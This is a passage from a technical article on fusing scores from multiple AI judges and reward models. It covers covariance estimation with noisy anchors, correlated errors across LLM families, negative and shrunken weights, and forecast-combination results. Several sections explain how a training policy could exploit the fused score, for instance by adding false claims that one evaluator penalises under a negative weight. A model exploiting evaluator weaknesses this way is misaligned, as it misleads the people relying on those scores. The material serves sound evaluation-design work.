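Pooling prompts can also make an evaluator look better than it is. Afrin and Shihab cite an audit by Eddie Landesberg that used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. In that audit, a judge's overall correlation with the labels greatly overstated its value for choosing the best of four responses, because much of the correlation came from differences between prompts.

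A similar calculation removes offsets between languages. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) uses double-centring to calculate a judge's offset specific to each language. This takes the judge's average score in the language, subtracts the judge's overall average and the language's overall average, and adds back the grand average. The method needs no labels, but it cannot determine the absolute level of the scores or the offset for a language the judge has not yet scored.

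### Measuring errors against an anchor

An exact check makes the best anchor because it has no error, but it exists only for some tasks and must distinguish between the responses. Afrin and Shihab tried unit tests from the coding benchmark HumanEval, but their 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every problem, so every response got the same mark. For open-ended tasks, the anchor has to be a human label or a stronger judge, and both have errors.

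Let η be the anchor's error and τ² its variance. The innovation for evaluator j is the anchor minus the calibrated score, or η − e_j. If the anchor's error is unrelated to the evaluators' errors, then

average of (innovation_i × innovation_j) = Σ_ij + τ²

This is the scalar form of the equation Bach and Ghil use to estimate model error, in which the second moment of the innovations equals the forecast error plus the observation noise. They subtract the known instrument noise, then the part of the forecast error that the ensemble's spread already accounts for. An evaluator has no ensemble, so only the first subtraction applies. If its innovations have a variance of 1.5 and the labels have a noise variance of 0.5, its error variance is 1.

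The developer therefore needs to know τ². If two people label the same responses and err independently, the developer can estimate τ² as half the variance of the difference between their labels. One person's labels are not enough to estimate it. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives an example with pass-or-fail labels in which an annotator who is wrong 20% of the time produces the same pattern of labels as one who is wrong 10% of the time, because the true pass rates differ.

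Any one set of innovations gives a very noisy estimate. With a fixed batch of labels the developer can average over the batch, but Bach and Ghil receive observations continuously and smooth the estimate over time:

next estimate = δ × (latest estimate) + (1 − δ) × (current estimate)

The constant δ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value gives a steadier but slower estimate.

Subtracting the noise can also produce an invalid covariance matrix, one that implies a negative variance for some weighted sum. Suppose the innovations of two evaluators have variances of 0.6 and 0.85 and a covariance of 0.7, and τ² is 0.5. Subtracting τ² from all three leaves variances of 0.1 and 0.35 and a covariance of 0.2. The two-evaluator formula then gives weights of 3 and −2 and a fused variance of −0.1.

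Bach and Ghil reduce this risk by starting from a valid matrix and keeping δ small, especially when the observations are noisy compared with the model error. If the matrix still becomes invalid, they raise any eigenvalue below a small positive threshold to that threshold. This repair can change the weights considerably. In the example, raising the negative eigenvalue to 0.01 gives weights of 1.85 and −0.85.

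### Finding the weights without labels

The minimum-variance weights do not require the subtraction at all. Add a constant k to every entry of Σ. For any weights that sum to one, the fused variance becomes

wᵀ(Σ + k**11**ᵀ)w = wᵀΣw + k(**1**ᵀw)² = wᵀΣw + k

The fused variance increases by the same k for every choice of weights, so the best weights stay the same. In the example above, the weights are 3 and −2 both before and after the subtraction, while the fused variance is 0.4 before it and −0.1 after it. A developer who needs only the weights can therefore skip the subtraction and use the second-moment matrix of the innovations, which is always valid.

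Label noise does change diagonal weights. If two evaluators have error variances of 1 and 2, the first should get a weight of 0.67, but label noise with a variance of 1 adds to both variances and reduces that weight to 0.60.

The same algebra allows the developer to find the weights without labels. If all slopes are equal and the errors are uncorrelated with quality, the covariance between two evaluators' scores within a prompt is

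Cov(score_i, score_j) = Var(q) + Σ_ij

The scores' covariance matrix is thus Σ with the same constant added to every entry, and it gives the same weights as Σ. It does not give the size of the fused error, because the fused score's variance is Var(q) plus the error variance, and the scores alone do not determine how much of the total comes from each.

This method requires the evaluators to have equal slopes. If quality has a variance of 1, the earlier evaluators with slopes of 1 and 0.1 have raw scores with variances of 2 and 0.05 and a covariance of 0.1. The formula then gives a weight of 1.03 to the nearly constant evaluator, whose slope is 0.1, and −0.03 to the useful one. Correcting this requires estimating the slopes, which takes labels or further assumptions in addition to the scores.

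### Why agreement does not rule out a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that evaluators' scores cannot reveal a shared error. If a function h(x,y) averages zero over the responses to each prompt, adding it to true quality and subtracting it from every evaluator's error leaves every score unchanged, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish the two cases. For instance, if all the evaluators give an extra point to answers with citations, their scores are the same whether citations make the answers better or the evaluators are all mistaken.

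Disagreement between evaluators measures only the errors that averaging reduces. Suppose each evaluator's error is a shared part c plus an individual part u_j, all independent. For J evaluators with equal weights, Afrin and Shihab derive

error variance of the average = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u)·(J − 1)/J

Disagreement here is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and its formula does not include c. The table applies these formulas to two invented panels of four evaluators.

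| Panel | Var(c) | Var(u) | Disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.925 |
| Mostly individual errors | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.325 |

The evaluators in the second panel disagree with each other nine times as much as those in the first, but their average is far more accurate. Differences between the evaluators' prompt offsets also add to the disagreement.

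### Using two anchors

A noisy anchor adds τ² to every entry of the estimated Σ, so its noise can't be distinguished from an error that all the evaluators share. Afrin and Shihab remove this noise with a second anchor. They measure every evaluator's errors against both anchors, then multiply evaluator i's error against the first by evaluator j's error against the second. These products average to Σ_ij if the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the evaluators' errors.

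In a simulation of 200,000 errors of a four-judge average, the true error variance was 0.625. With one anchor, the estimate rose from 0.621 to 1.626 as the anchor's noise variance went from 0 to 1. With two anchors, it stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

Taking the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt also removes the offsets. Suppose one response leads another by 1.5 points on the fused score, 0.5 on the first anchor and 1.0 on the second. The fused lead differs from the anchors' leads by 1.0 and 0.5, and half the product of these differences is 0.25. Averaging this quantity over many pairs gives an estimate of the fused score's error variance.

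Independent anchors are hard to find. If the anchors' errors have a covariance of κ, every entry of the estimated Σ is too large by κ. It is worse if the anchors and evaluators share a mistake equally, such as overrating confident answers, because that mistake cancels out of the estimate.

Afrin and Shihab compared reward models from the Llama and Mistral families as anchors. Their rank correlation was 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If each anchor's score were true quality plus independent noise, the correlation should be positive, so the negative figure suggests that at least one anchor was not measuring the intended quality. Afrin and Shihab suggest using anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a separate judge.

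Sunkavalli drops the assumption that the anchors are free of the judges' shared error and tries to estimate how much of it they contain. The method requires at least two judges and two anchors, and assumes that quality and one shared error affect every judge equally. Let K be the covariance between two judges, P the covariance between the two anchors, and M_1 and M_2 the covariances between the judges' average and each anchor. Then

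Var(q) = (K·P − M_1·M_2) / (K + P − M_1 − M_2)

The variance of the shared error is K minus the variance of quality. For example, if K is 1.5, P is 1, M_1 is 1 and M_2 is 1.25, quality has a variance of 1 and the shared error has a variance of 0.5. The formula fails if either anchor contains as much of the shared error as the judges do, because the denominator is then zero.

Both real panels that Sunkavalli tested, one of human raters and one of the six AI judges, failed a preliminary check of the method's assumptions. Applying the method to the AI judges anyway gave estimates of 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03 for three synthetic anchors whose true correlations with the shared error were 0, 0.4 and 0.7. In addition, no number of anchors can determine the correlations if both judges and anchors use rating scales such as 1 to 5 and the developer does not assume that the steps are equally spaced.

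### Modelling hidden common causes

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, replace the anchor with assumptions about the structure of the scores. They treat true quality as one hidden cause of the judges' scores and features such as length or style as others. The version for numerical scores, CARE-SVD, works in four steps:

1. Estimate the covariance matrix of the judges' scores and invert it. If every variable is normally distributed, a zero in the inverse means that two judges' scores are unrelated once the other judges' scores are known.
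2. Write the inverse as S − L. The matrix S is mostly zeros and holds direct links between particular judges. The matrix L has low rank and holds the effect of the hidden causes. The algorithm picks the S and L that best fit the data, with penalties for non-zero entries in S and for complexity in L.
3. Find the eigenvectors of L. Each one shows how strongly a hidden cause is linked to each judge.
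4. Take the strongest hidden cause to be quality, and weight the judges by their links to it.

The theory behind this requires the hidden causes to be independent, to differ in strength, and to have orthogonal patterns of links to the judges, as when each judge responds to only one cause. Small departures from orthogonality cause small errors in the result. But an error that all judges make equally has the same pattern of links as quality itself, so the two patterns are as far from orthogonal as possible.

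Step 4 also assumes that quality causes more of the shared variation than any bias does. When this may not hold, Zhao and colleagues suggest picking either the hidden cause that best matches a small set of human ratings or the one that affects the judges most evenly. The second method could select a bias if it affects the judges evenly.

Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that it is impossible to tell from the data alone which cause of the scores is quality. In their example, quality and an irrelevant feature have equal strength and orthogonal patterns. Rotating the two patterns into each other leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so quality could not be identified even with unlimited scores.

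CARE did well in many tests despite these assumptions. With 11 to 20 open-weight judges, CARE-SVD had a lower mean error than plain averaging on all six datasets with numerical scores, and the reduction averaged about 17%. It was less accurate than plain averaging on three of six classification and preference datasets. The largest gap was on SHP, a set of human preferences between forum answers, where its accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% for plain averaging. A second version, CARE-Tensor, beat plain averaging on all six of those datasets. It assumes that the judges fall into three groups whose scores are independent once the hidden causes are known.

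Shin and Sala obtain the missing information by rewriting responses. A rewrite changes a feature such as formatting or length but is meant to keep the quality the same, so any change in a judge's score is an error. If all the judges' scores rise together, the shared error can be detected without a label. The method reduces the influence of the score patterns that respond most to rewrites, and gives less weight to judges whose scores are sensitive to rewriting.

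With 32 pairs for each kind of rewrite, the method beat every competing method, including CARE, on 11 of 12 datasets. Choosing the rewrites and settings still required labelled validation data. Shin and Sala acknowledge that a rewrite may alter quality by accident, and the method can find only biases related to the features someone chose to vary. The size of a score change also depends on how drastic the rewrite is, so it does not directly give the error variance on ordinary responses.

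### How many labels are needed

Estimating the weights takes fewer labels than estimating the size of the fused error. With J evaluators, normally distributed errors and exact labels, weights estimated from m pairs of responses raise the variance of the fused error above its minimum by a fraction (J − 1)/(m − J) on average. For five evaluators and 80 pairs, the increase is about 5%. Estimating the weights from scores alone takes more pairs, because variation in response quality then acts as noise.

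The table gives calculated requirements for five evaluators with equal slopes, a minimum fused error variance of 0.5 and a quality variance of 2.

| Goal | Data | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance within 1% of the minimum | Scores only | 2,000 |
| Average variance within 1% of the minimum | Exact labels | 400 |
| Fused error variance known to within 10%, with 95% confidence | Exact labels | 770 |
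| Fused error variance known to within 10%, with 95% confidence | Labels with a known noise variance of 0.5 | 3,100 |

Estimating the slopes also requires labels. If an evaluator's noise variance equals the variance of quality and its true slope is 1, an estimate from 400 exactly labelled pairs has a standard error of about 0.05.

Hidden-cause models can need far more data. For CARE-SVD, the error in the estimated patterns shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of scored responses, and grows as the gap in strength between hidden causes narrows. Halving that gap quadruples the number of responses needed for the same error. With 500 items, Sunkavalli's method gives a 95% interval about 0.24 wide for an anchor's correlation with the shared error, but only in simulations that satisfy the method's assumptions.

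To check an estimate, a developer can compute the weights without some of the labelled prompts, then compare the fused score's innovations on those prompts with the variance that the estimated Σ predicts. The developer can also resample whole prompts to see how much the weights and variances would change with different data. Resampling individual responses would exaggerate the precision, because responses to the same prompt are not independent.

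A guarantee without the assumption of normal errors is much more expensive. Afrin and Shihab derive an upper limit on the fused error variance that assumes only a known range for the scores and suitable anchors. To the estimated variance it adds

C_1·C_2·√(log(1/p) / 2m)

Here p is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong, and C_1 and C_2 are the largest possible errors in the difference between two responses, measured against each anchor. With 80 pairs of maths answers, C_1 = C_2 = 2 and p = 0.025, the added term was 0.61, while the median estimated variance was 0.017. The resulting certificate, a bound on how far a search could exploit the errors, was uninformative for all 855 combinations of panel, weighting rule and number of candidates. Reducing the added term to the size of the estimated variance would take about 100,000 pairs.

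The limit is so loose partly because it allows for rare, large errors that a small sample could miss. If one response in 1,000 has such an error, a sample of 80 pairs (160 responses) has only a 15% chance of including one, while a best-of-K search over 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance.

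## Choosing weights when errors are correlated

The general formula turns a developer's estimate of Σ into weights. When the evaluators' errors are strongly correlated, those weights can be large, negative and sensitive to small mistakes in the estimate. The developer can use them anyway, restrict them, or ignore some or all of the covariances. How much this choice matters depends on how much independent information the evaluators provide.

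### How many independent evaluators a panel is worth

Suppose J evaluators have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. Their average has an error variance of

σ²·(1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

With independent errors the variance would be σ²/J. The panel is therefore worth the following number of independent evaluators:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

The statistician Leslie Kish used the same formula for survey samples. Nine evaluators are equivalent to 5 independent ones if ρ is 0.1, 2.1 if it is 0.4, and 1.2 if it is 0.8. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many evaluators the developer adds, because averaging doesn't remove the shared part of the error, which has variance ρσ². Equal weights are the minimum-variance weights for such a panel, so no other weighting can exceed this limit.

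For evaluators with unequal variances, Afrin and Shihab calculate the effective number of evaluators by multiplying J by the sum of the variances and dividing by the sum of all the entries in Σ. Their panels of four judges had an effective number of about 1.5. This formula compares the plain average with a typical member of the panel, and the best member may be more accurate than either. For example, two evaluators with error variances of 1 and 4 and an error correlation of 0.8 have an effective number of 1.22, but their average has an error variance of 2.05, about twice that of the first evaluator alone.

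In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli measured the effective number for nine AI judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of them. The mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Panels of five were equivalent to 1.96 on average. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

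A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli also simulated judges with the same error rates at each level of difficulty but independent errors, and their majority vote was right about 94% of the time. Three other ways of combining the real judges' votes recovered little of this gap:

- Weighting judges by their accuracy raised the figure to 72.2%.
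- The Dawid-Skene method, which infers each judge's error rates from the votes without using labels, lowered it to 70.7%.
- Weights from the inverse of the error-correlation matrix raised it to 72.4%.

Across four datasets, the first two methods closed at most 11% of the gap. The inverse-correlation weights closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench, a set of preference comparisons, but on another dataset they lowered accuracy from 88.7% to 86.2%. These weights use only correlations, so they don't reflect differences in accuracy between judges. The best single judge beat every combination on three of the four datasets, although identifying it requires labels.

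These results concern votes between fixed options. Numerical scores may have different correlations, though not necessarily lower ones. The errors of the six small judges in *JudgeMoE* had an average correlation of 0.78, which would make them equivalent to only 1.2 independent judges.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Judges from different companies can still make correlated errors. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was 0.44 for two judges from the same family and averaged 0.39 for judges from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changing the prompt's wording or the sampling temperature made almost no difference, but asking the judges to reason step by step raised the mean correlation to 0.456.

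*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found correlated errors among more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture or a similar size, agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for these factors.

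Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants' CVs matched vacancies, and compared the ratings with human ones. Of their tests, this is the most similar to scoring responses. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from noise in the human ratings, because the same noise enters every model's measured error.

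Accuracy by itself makes models agree, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each sampled from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what that probability would be for independent models of the same accuracy. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared models from different developers within each group, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

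Neither paper establishes the cause of the trend. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture, Mamba, did not seem to eliminate it.

An evaluator's errors also depend on how similar it is to the model it scores. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. One way this happens, according to Kim and colleagues, is that a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. A policy built on a model similar to its evaluators may therefore make the errors that they miss.

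When errors are strongly correlated, a panel can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

### Two correlated evaluators

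To illustrate the effect of correlation on the weights, we assume that the two evaluators, whose errors have variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.8, are both unbiased and have a slope of 1. The standard deviations of their errors are 1 and 2, so the covariance is 0.8 × 1 × 2 = 1.6.

The diagonal formula ignores the covariance. It gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and reports a fused variance of 0.8. The true variance of that combination is

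0.8²·1 + 0.2²·4 + 2·0.8·0.2·1.6 = 1.312

This is 31% higher than the variance of the first evaluator alone, so adding the second evaluator made the score worse while appearing to improve it. With these variances, diagonal weights do worse than the first evaluator alone whenever the correlation exceeds 0.31.

The general formula gives the first evaluator a weight of

(4 − 1.6) / (1 + 4 − 2·1.6) = 4/3

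and the second a weight of −1/3. The fused variance is then 0.8. By coincidence, this is the figure that the diagonal formula wrongly reported for its own weights.

To see why a negative weight helps, write the fused score as

s_1 − (1/3)·(s_2 − s_1)

True quality cancels out of the difference s_2 − s_1, leaving only the difference between the errors. When the first evaluator overrates a response by one point, the second overrates it by 1.6 points on average, so a positive difference suggests that both scores are too high. If the second evaluator scores a response three points above the first, the best estimate of the first evaluator's error is +1, so the formula subtracts one point from the first score.

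With two evaluators, the less accurate one gets a negative weight when the correlation between their errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. That ratio is 0.5 here. Negative weights are therefore common when evaluators differ in accuracy and make similar mistakes.

### What a negative weight rewards

A negative weight on the second evaluator means that the fused score rises when that evaluator's score falls and the first evaluator's score stays the same. Suppose a policy adds a false claim that lowers a response's true quality by three points. The first evaluator's score does not change, while the second's correctly falls by three points. With weights of 4/3 and −1/3, the fused score rises by one point. With diagonal weights it would fall by 0.6 points, and with the first evaluator alone it would stay the same.

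Such cases may be rare enough among the reference policy's responses for the negative weight to reduce the average squared error. Training makes them more common, because the score rewards them. The policy can also raise its score by writing in a style that the second evaluator dislikes, whether or not the style affects quality.

The negative weight also depends on an accurate estimate of the correlation. The table shows the true fused variance for several sets of weights when the correlation is 0.8, as assumed, and when it is lower.

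| Weights | First, second | Variance at 0.8 | Variance at 0.5 | Variance at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50, 0.50 | 2.05 | 1.75 | 1.45 |
| Diagonal | 0.80, 0.20 | 1.31 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| First evaluator only | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the covariance | 0.94, 0.06 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| Full covariance | 1.33, −0.33 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 1.87 |

The full-covariance weights are the best choice when the correlation between the evaluators' errors is 0.8, but they do worse than the first evaluator alone when it is below 0.69. The correlation is measured on the reference policy's responses, and it can fall that far or change sign as the policy trains.

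### Non-negative weights

The simplest remedy is to minimise wᵀΣw subject to w_j ≥ 0 and Σ_j w_j = 1. Standard quadratic-programming software solves this quickly. A fall in one evaluator's score then cannot raise the fused score.

Weights that satisfy the constraint are optimal exactly when the errors of all evaluators with positive weight have the same covariance with the fused error, and the error of every excluded evaluator has a covariance at least that high. In the example, the solution uses only the first evaluator. The fused error is then the first evaluator's error, which has a covariance of 1 with itself, while the second evaluator's error has a covariance of 1.6 with it. The constraint raises the variance of the fused error from 0.8 to 1.

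Ihsine and Ihsine (2026), in *Governed Human–AI Prioritization Under Uncertainty*, tested similar choices in a simulation of software-effort estimates, which predict how much work a task will take. They simulated four estimators, representing an expert, a comparison with past projects, a formula and an AI model, and kept each one's bias and error size fixed while raising the correlation between errors from 0 to 0.8. They fitted weights on 2,500 simulated tasks and tested them on 10,000 others, repeating this 30 times. The table gives the mean absolute error.

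| Correlation | Weights of 1/mean squared error | Fitted non-negative weights | Equal weights | Best estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.615 | 0.615 | 0.635 | 1.063 |
| 0.4 | 0.902 | 0.889 | 0.931 | 1.065 |
| 0.6 | 1.017 | 0.980 | 1.050 | 1.063 |
| 0.8 | 1.115 | 1.046 | 1.152 | 1.064 |

The first set of weights is the diagonal rule, with squared bias counted as part of each estimator's error. With independent errors, these weights reduced error by 42.2% compared with the best single estimator. The reduction was 4.4% at a correlation of 0.6, and at 0.8 the combination was 4.8% worse than the best estimator. The fitted non-negative weights were still 1.7% better than the best estimator at 0.8. These results agree with the two-evaluator calculation, but the simulation does not measure how correlated real reward models' errors are. It also used enough data to make estimation error negligible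 and did not test negative weights.

### Shrinking the covariance matrix

With limited data, the developer may not know the covariances well enough to use them in full. Shrinkage mixes the estimated matrix with a simpler target:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α)·Σ_estimated + α·target

If the target keeps the estimated variances and sets the covariances to zero, α = 0 gives the full-covariance weights and α = 1 gives the diagonal weights. The "half the covariance" row in the earlier table uses α = 0.5. Its weights are never the best in the table, but the variance they give stays between 0.94 and 1.08 across all three correlations. If the target instead gives every evaluator the same variance and sets the covariances to zero, more shrinkage moves the weights towards equality. The Ledoit-Wolf method uses this second target and estimates α from the data.

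Shrinkage matters most when evaluators are nearly copies of each other. Suppose two have error variances of 1 and 1.1. If their covariance is 1.04, the formula gives weights of 3 and −2. If it is 1.00, the weights are 1 and 0. A 4% sampling error in the covariance is therefore enough to produce the extreme weights. Statisticians call a covariance matrix this sensitive to small errors ill-conditioned, and measure the problem with the condition number, the ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest.

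Afrin and Shihab tried Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage and non-negative weights together on five judges. A small language model wrote 32 candidate answers to each of 120 school maths problems, and each rule was used to select one answer per problem. The selected answer was correct for 10.8% of problems with the covariance weights, 10.0% with the plain average, and 7.5% with the best single judge. None of the differences from the plain average was statistically significant. The test had little power because the model solved only 3% of items, and most problems had no correct candidate.

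The rules differed more clearly in how much they overrated the answers they chose. The best single judge overrated its choices by 0.104 more than the plain average did (95% interval 0.067 to 0.144), while the covariance weights overrated theirs by about as much as the plain average. A single judge can therefore be a poor choice for selection even when it is accurate on ordinary responses, because its errors are not averaged with those of other judges.

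### Inflating the variance

Inflation keeps the weights and corrects the reported variance. In scalar form, the factor that Bach and Ghil use is

λ = (mean squared innovation − variance of the label noise) / predicted variance

Here the innovations are those of the fused score. In the two-evaluator example, the diagonal weights predict a variance of 0.8, but the true variance is 1.312, so λ, the ratio of true to predicted variance, is 1.64. In a combined weather forecast, the error did not fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of models, as it would have if the models had been unbiased and independent, and the forecast needed factors as large as 4.

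Multiplying all of Σ by λ does not change the weights, because λ cancels in the formula. Inflation therefore cannot make diagonal weights rank responses better. It does affect how much weight the fused score gets when it is combined with a more reliable measurement. For example, if a human rating has a noise variance of 0.5, its gain is 0.62 with the fused score's uninflated variance of 0.8 and 0.72 with the corrected variance. The higher gain moves the final estimate further towards the human rating.

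### Covariance intersection

Sometimes a developer knows roughly how accurate each evaluator is but nothing about the correlations. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann developed covariance intersection for this situation, which arises when robots or tracking stations exchange estimates that may rest on the same data. *State Estimation* (2026) gives the rule for two estimates with covariance matrices P_1 and P_2:

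P⁻¹ = ω·P_1⁻¹ + (1 − ω)·P_2⁻¹

The fused estimate weights the two inputs by ω·P·P_1⁻¹ and (1 − ω)·P·P_2⁻¹. For any fixed ω between 0 and 1, P is an upper bound on the true error covariance, whatever the correlation. The user normally picks the ω that makes P smallest. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) notes that the bound requires P_1 and P_2 not to understate the errors. An evaluator whose errors grow during training can break that condition.

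Covariance intersection is of limited use for single scores. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Treating them as independent would give a variance of 0.5, while covariance intersection gives 1. If the variances differ, P is smallest when all the weight is on the more accurate estimate, so with variances of 1 and 4, covariance intersection selects the first evaluator.

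The method can do more when evaluators score several criteria separately. Suppose evaluator A has an error variance of 1 on accuracy and 4 on clarity, while evaluator B has 4 on accuracy and 1 on clarity. Each evaluator's errors on the two criteria are uncorrelated. The developer wants to estimate the sum of accuracy and clarity but does not know how A's errors relate to B's.

| Method | Highest possible error variance of the sum |
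|---|---|
| Use A or B for both criteria | 5 |
| Use A for accuracy and B for clarity | 4 |
| Covariance intersection with ω = 0.5 | 3.2 |

On each criterion, covariance intersection gives the more accurate evaluator a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2. Its bound allows for the worst possible correlation, so it gives up much of the benefit when errors are independent. In this example, independent errors would give a true variance of 1.6, half the bound.

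### Equal weights and the forecast combination puzzle

Plain averages of forecasts often beat combinations with estimated weights. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, a name that James Stock and Mark Watson introduced in 2004. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews five decades of research and concludes that simple averages are hard to beat. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data, ahead of many far more complicated methods.

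The main explanation is that forecasters have to estimate Σ from a limited record, which introduces error into the weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes research showing that the estimated weights can be further from the true optimum than equal weights are. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), Smith and Wallis showed that this estimation error can make the plain average more accurate if the best weights are nearly equal.

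The calculations in the previous section show when estimated weights do worse than equal weights. Suppose five evaluators have uncorrelated errors, three with a variance of 1 and two with a variance of 1.5. Equal weights give a fused variance of 0.240, which is 4% above the minimum of 0.231. Weights estimated from m exactly labelled pairs give a variance that is on average a fraction 4/(m − 5) above the minimum, so they do worse than equal weights until m reaches 105. If the developer estimates the weights from scores alone and quality has a variance of 2, they need about 970 pairs to match equal weights.

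In the two-evaluator example, by contrast, equal weights have a variance of 2.05, against a minimum of 0.8, so even badly estimated weights are an improvement. The puzzle is a reason to prefer equal weights among evaluators with similar accuracy and correlations, but a poor reason to give a weak evaluator the same weight as a strong one.

Another explanation is that the relationships between variables can change suddenly. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* cites work showing that estimated weights can then lose to the plain average if all the models are misspecified. This is a particular concern for reward models because training changes the responses they score.

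It is also hard to tell which weights are better. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that two sets of weights on the same models must differ surprisingly widely before the usual tests can detect a difference in accuracy. A developer who compares weightings on a few hundred labelled prompts may therefore find that none is clearly better, as Afrin and Shihab did. In that case, equal weights have the advantage of needing no further estimation.

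### Evaluators with different signal strengths

The formula Σ⁻¹**1** assumes that every evaluator's score rises at the same rate with true quality. If the rates differ, a developer can calibrate the scores first or use a variant of the formula that accounts for the rates. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) uses the variant. SLOP stands for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, which combines models by adding weighted log-probabilities and reward scores.

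For pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, let μ_j be the average lead that evaluator j gives the correct response, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the leads. The fused lead has a mean of wᵀμ and a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣw). The ratio of the two is highest when

w is proportional to Σ⁻¹μ

If the leads are normally distributed, these weights give the highest probability of ranking the correct response first. When all the μ_j are equal, they are proportional to the minimum-variance weights. More generally, they give the same ranking as dividing each score by its slope and then applying the minimum-variance formula.

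The difference can reverse the sign of a weight. Suppose the leads again have variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.8, but average 1 for the first evaluator and 2 for the second. The variant gives the second evaluator half the weight of the first instead of a negative weight. This combination ranks 85% of pairs correctly, compared with 84% for the first evaluator alone. With weights of 4/3 and −1/3, the combination would rank only 77% correctly. A negative weight may therefore mean that the developer has not put the scores on a common scale.

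A negative weight can also be right for an evaluator that is wrong more often than chance. In one SLOP experiment on multiple-choice questions, the fitted weight on an artificial reward model became negative when the model's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of random guessing.

The SLOP paper also tested the weights on school maths problems. One of four small language models wrote up to 200 candidate answers per problem, and all four scored each candidate by the average log-probability of its tokens. The researchers estimated μ and Σ from 200 problems with known answers and tested on 1,119 others. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over different numbers of candidates.

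| Model that wrote the answers | No selection | Equal weights | Diagonal Σ | Full Σ | Weights fitted to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 55.5 | 47.1 | 43.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 56.0 | 57.2 | 62.9 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 71.6 | 76.5 | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.3 | 83.8 | 83.7 | 84.3 |

The full covariance matrix helped considerably with Qwen2's answers, made little difference with those of Qwen3 and Phi, and failed with Gemma's. The researchers suggest that ill-conditioning caused the failure, since the condition number was 4,257 for Gemma and below 100 for the others. This may not fully explain it, because the diagonal version, which does not invert correlated terms, also did much worse than equal weights on Gemma's answers. Fitting the weights directly to accuracy on the 200 labelled problems was the most reliable method. It does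 not assume normal errors, but it requires labels and, like the formula, can produce negative weights.

### Which weights to use

For training or search, non-negative weights from a shrunken covariance matrix are a reasonable starting point. They account for correlated errors without rewarding an output for scoring low on any evaluator. The developer can compare them with equal weights and with the best single evaluator on held-out labels.

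| Choice | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | Rating a fixed set of responses, with many labels and a well-conditioned Σ | Can reward low scores from an evaluator |
| Non-negative weights | Training or search when the correlations are fairly well known | Higher variance than the full formula if Σ is accurate |
| Shrinkage | Few labels, or evaluators that are nearly copies | The developer must choose a target and α |
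| Inflation | Combining the fused score with anchors, or reporting its uncertainty | Does not improve the ranking |
| Covariance intersection | Scores on several criteria with unknown correlations | Very cautious if errors are nearly independent |
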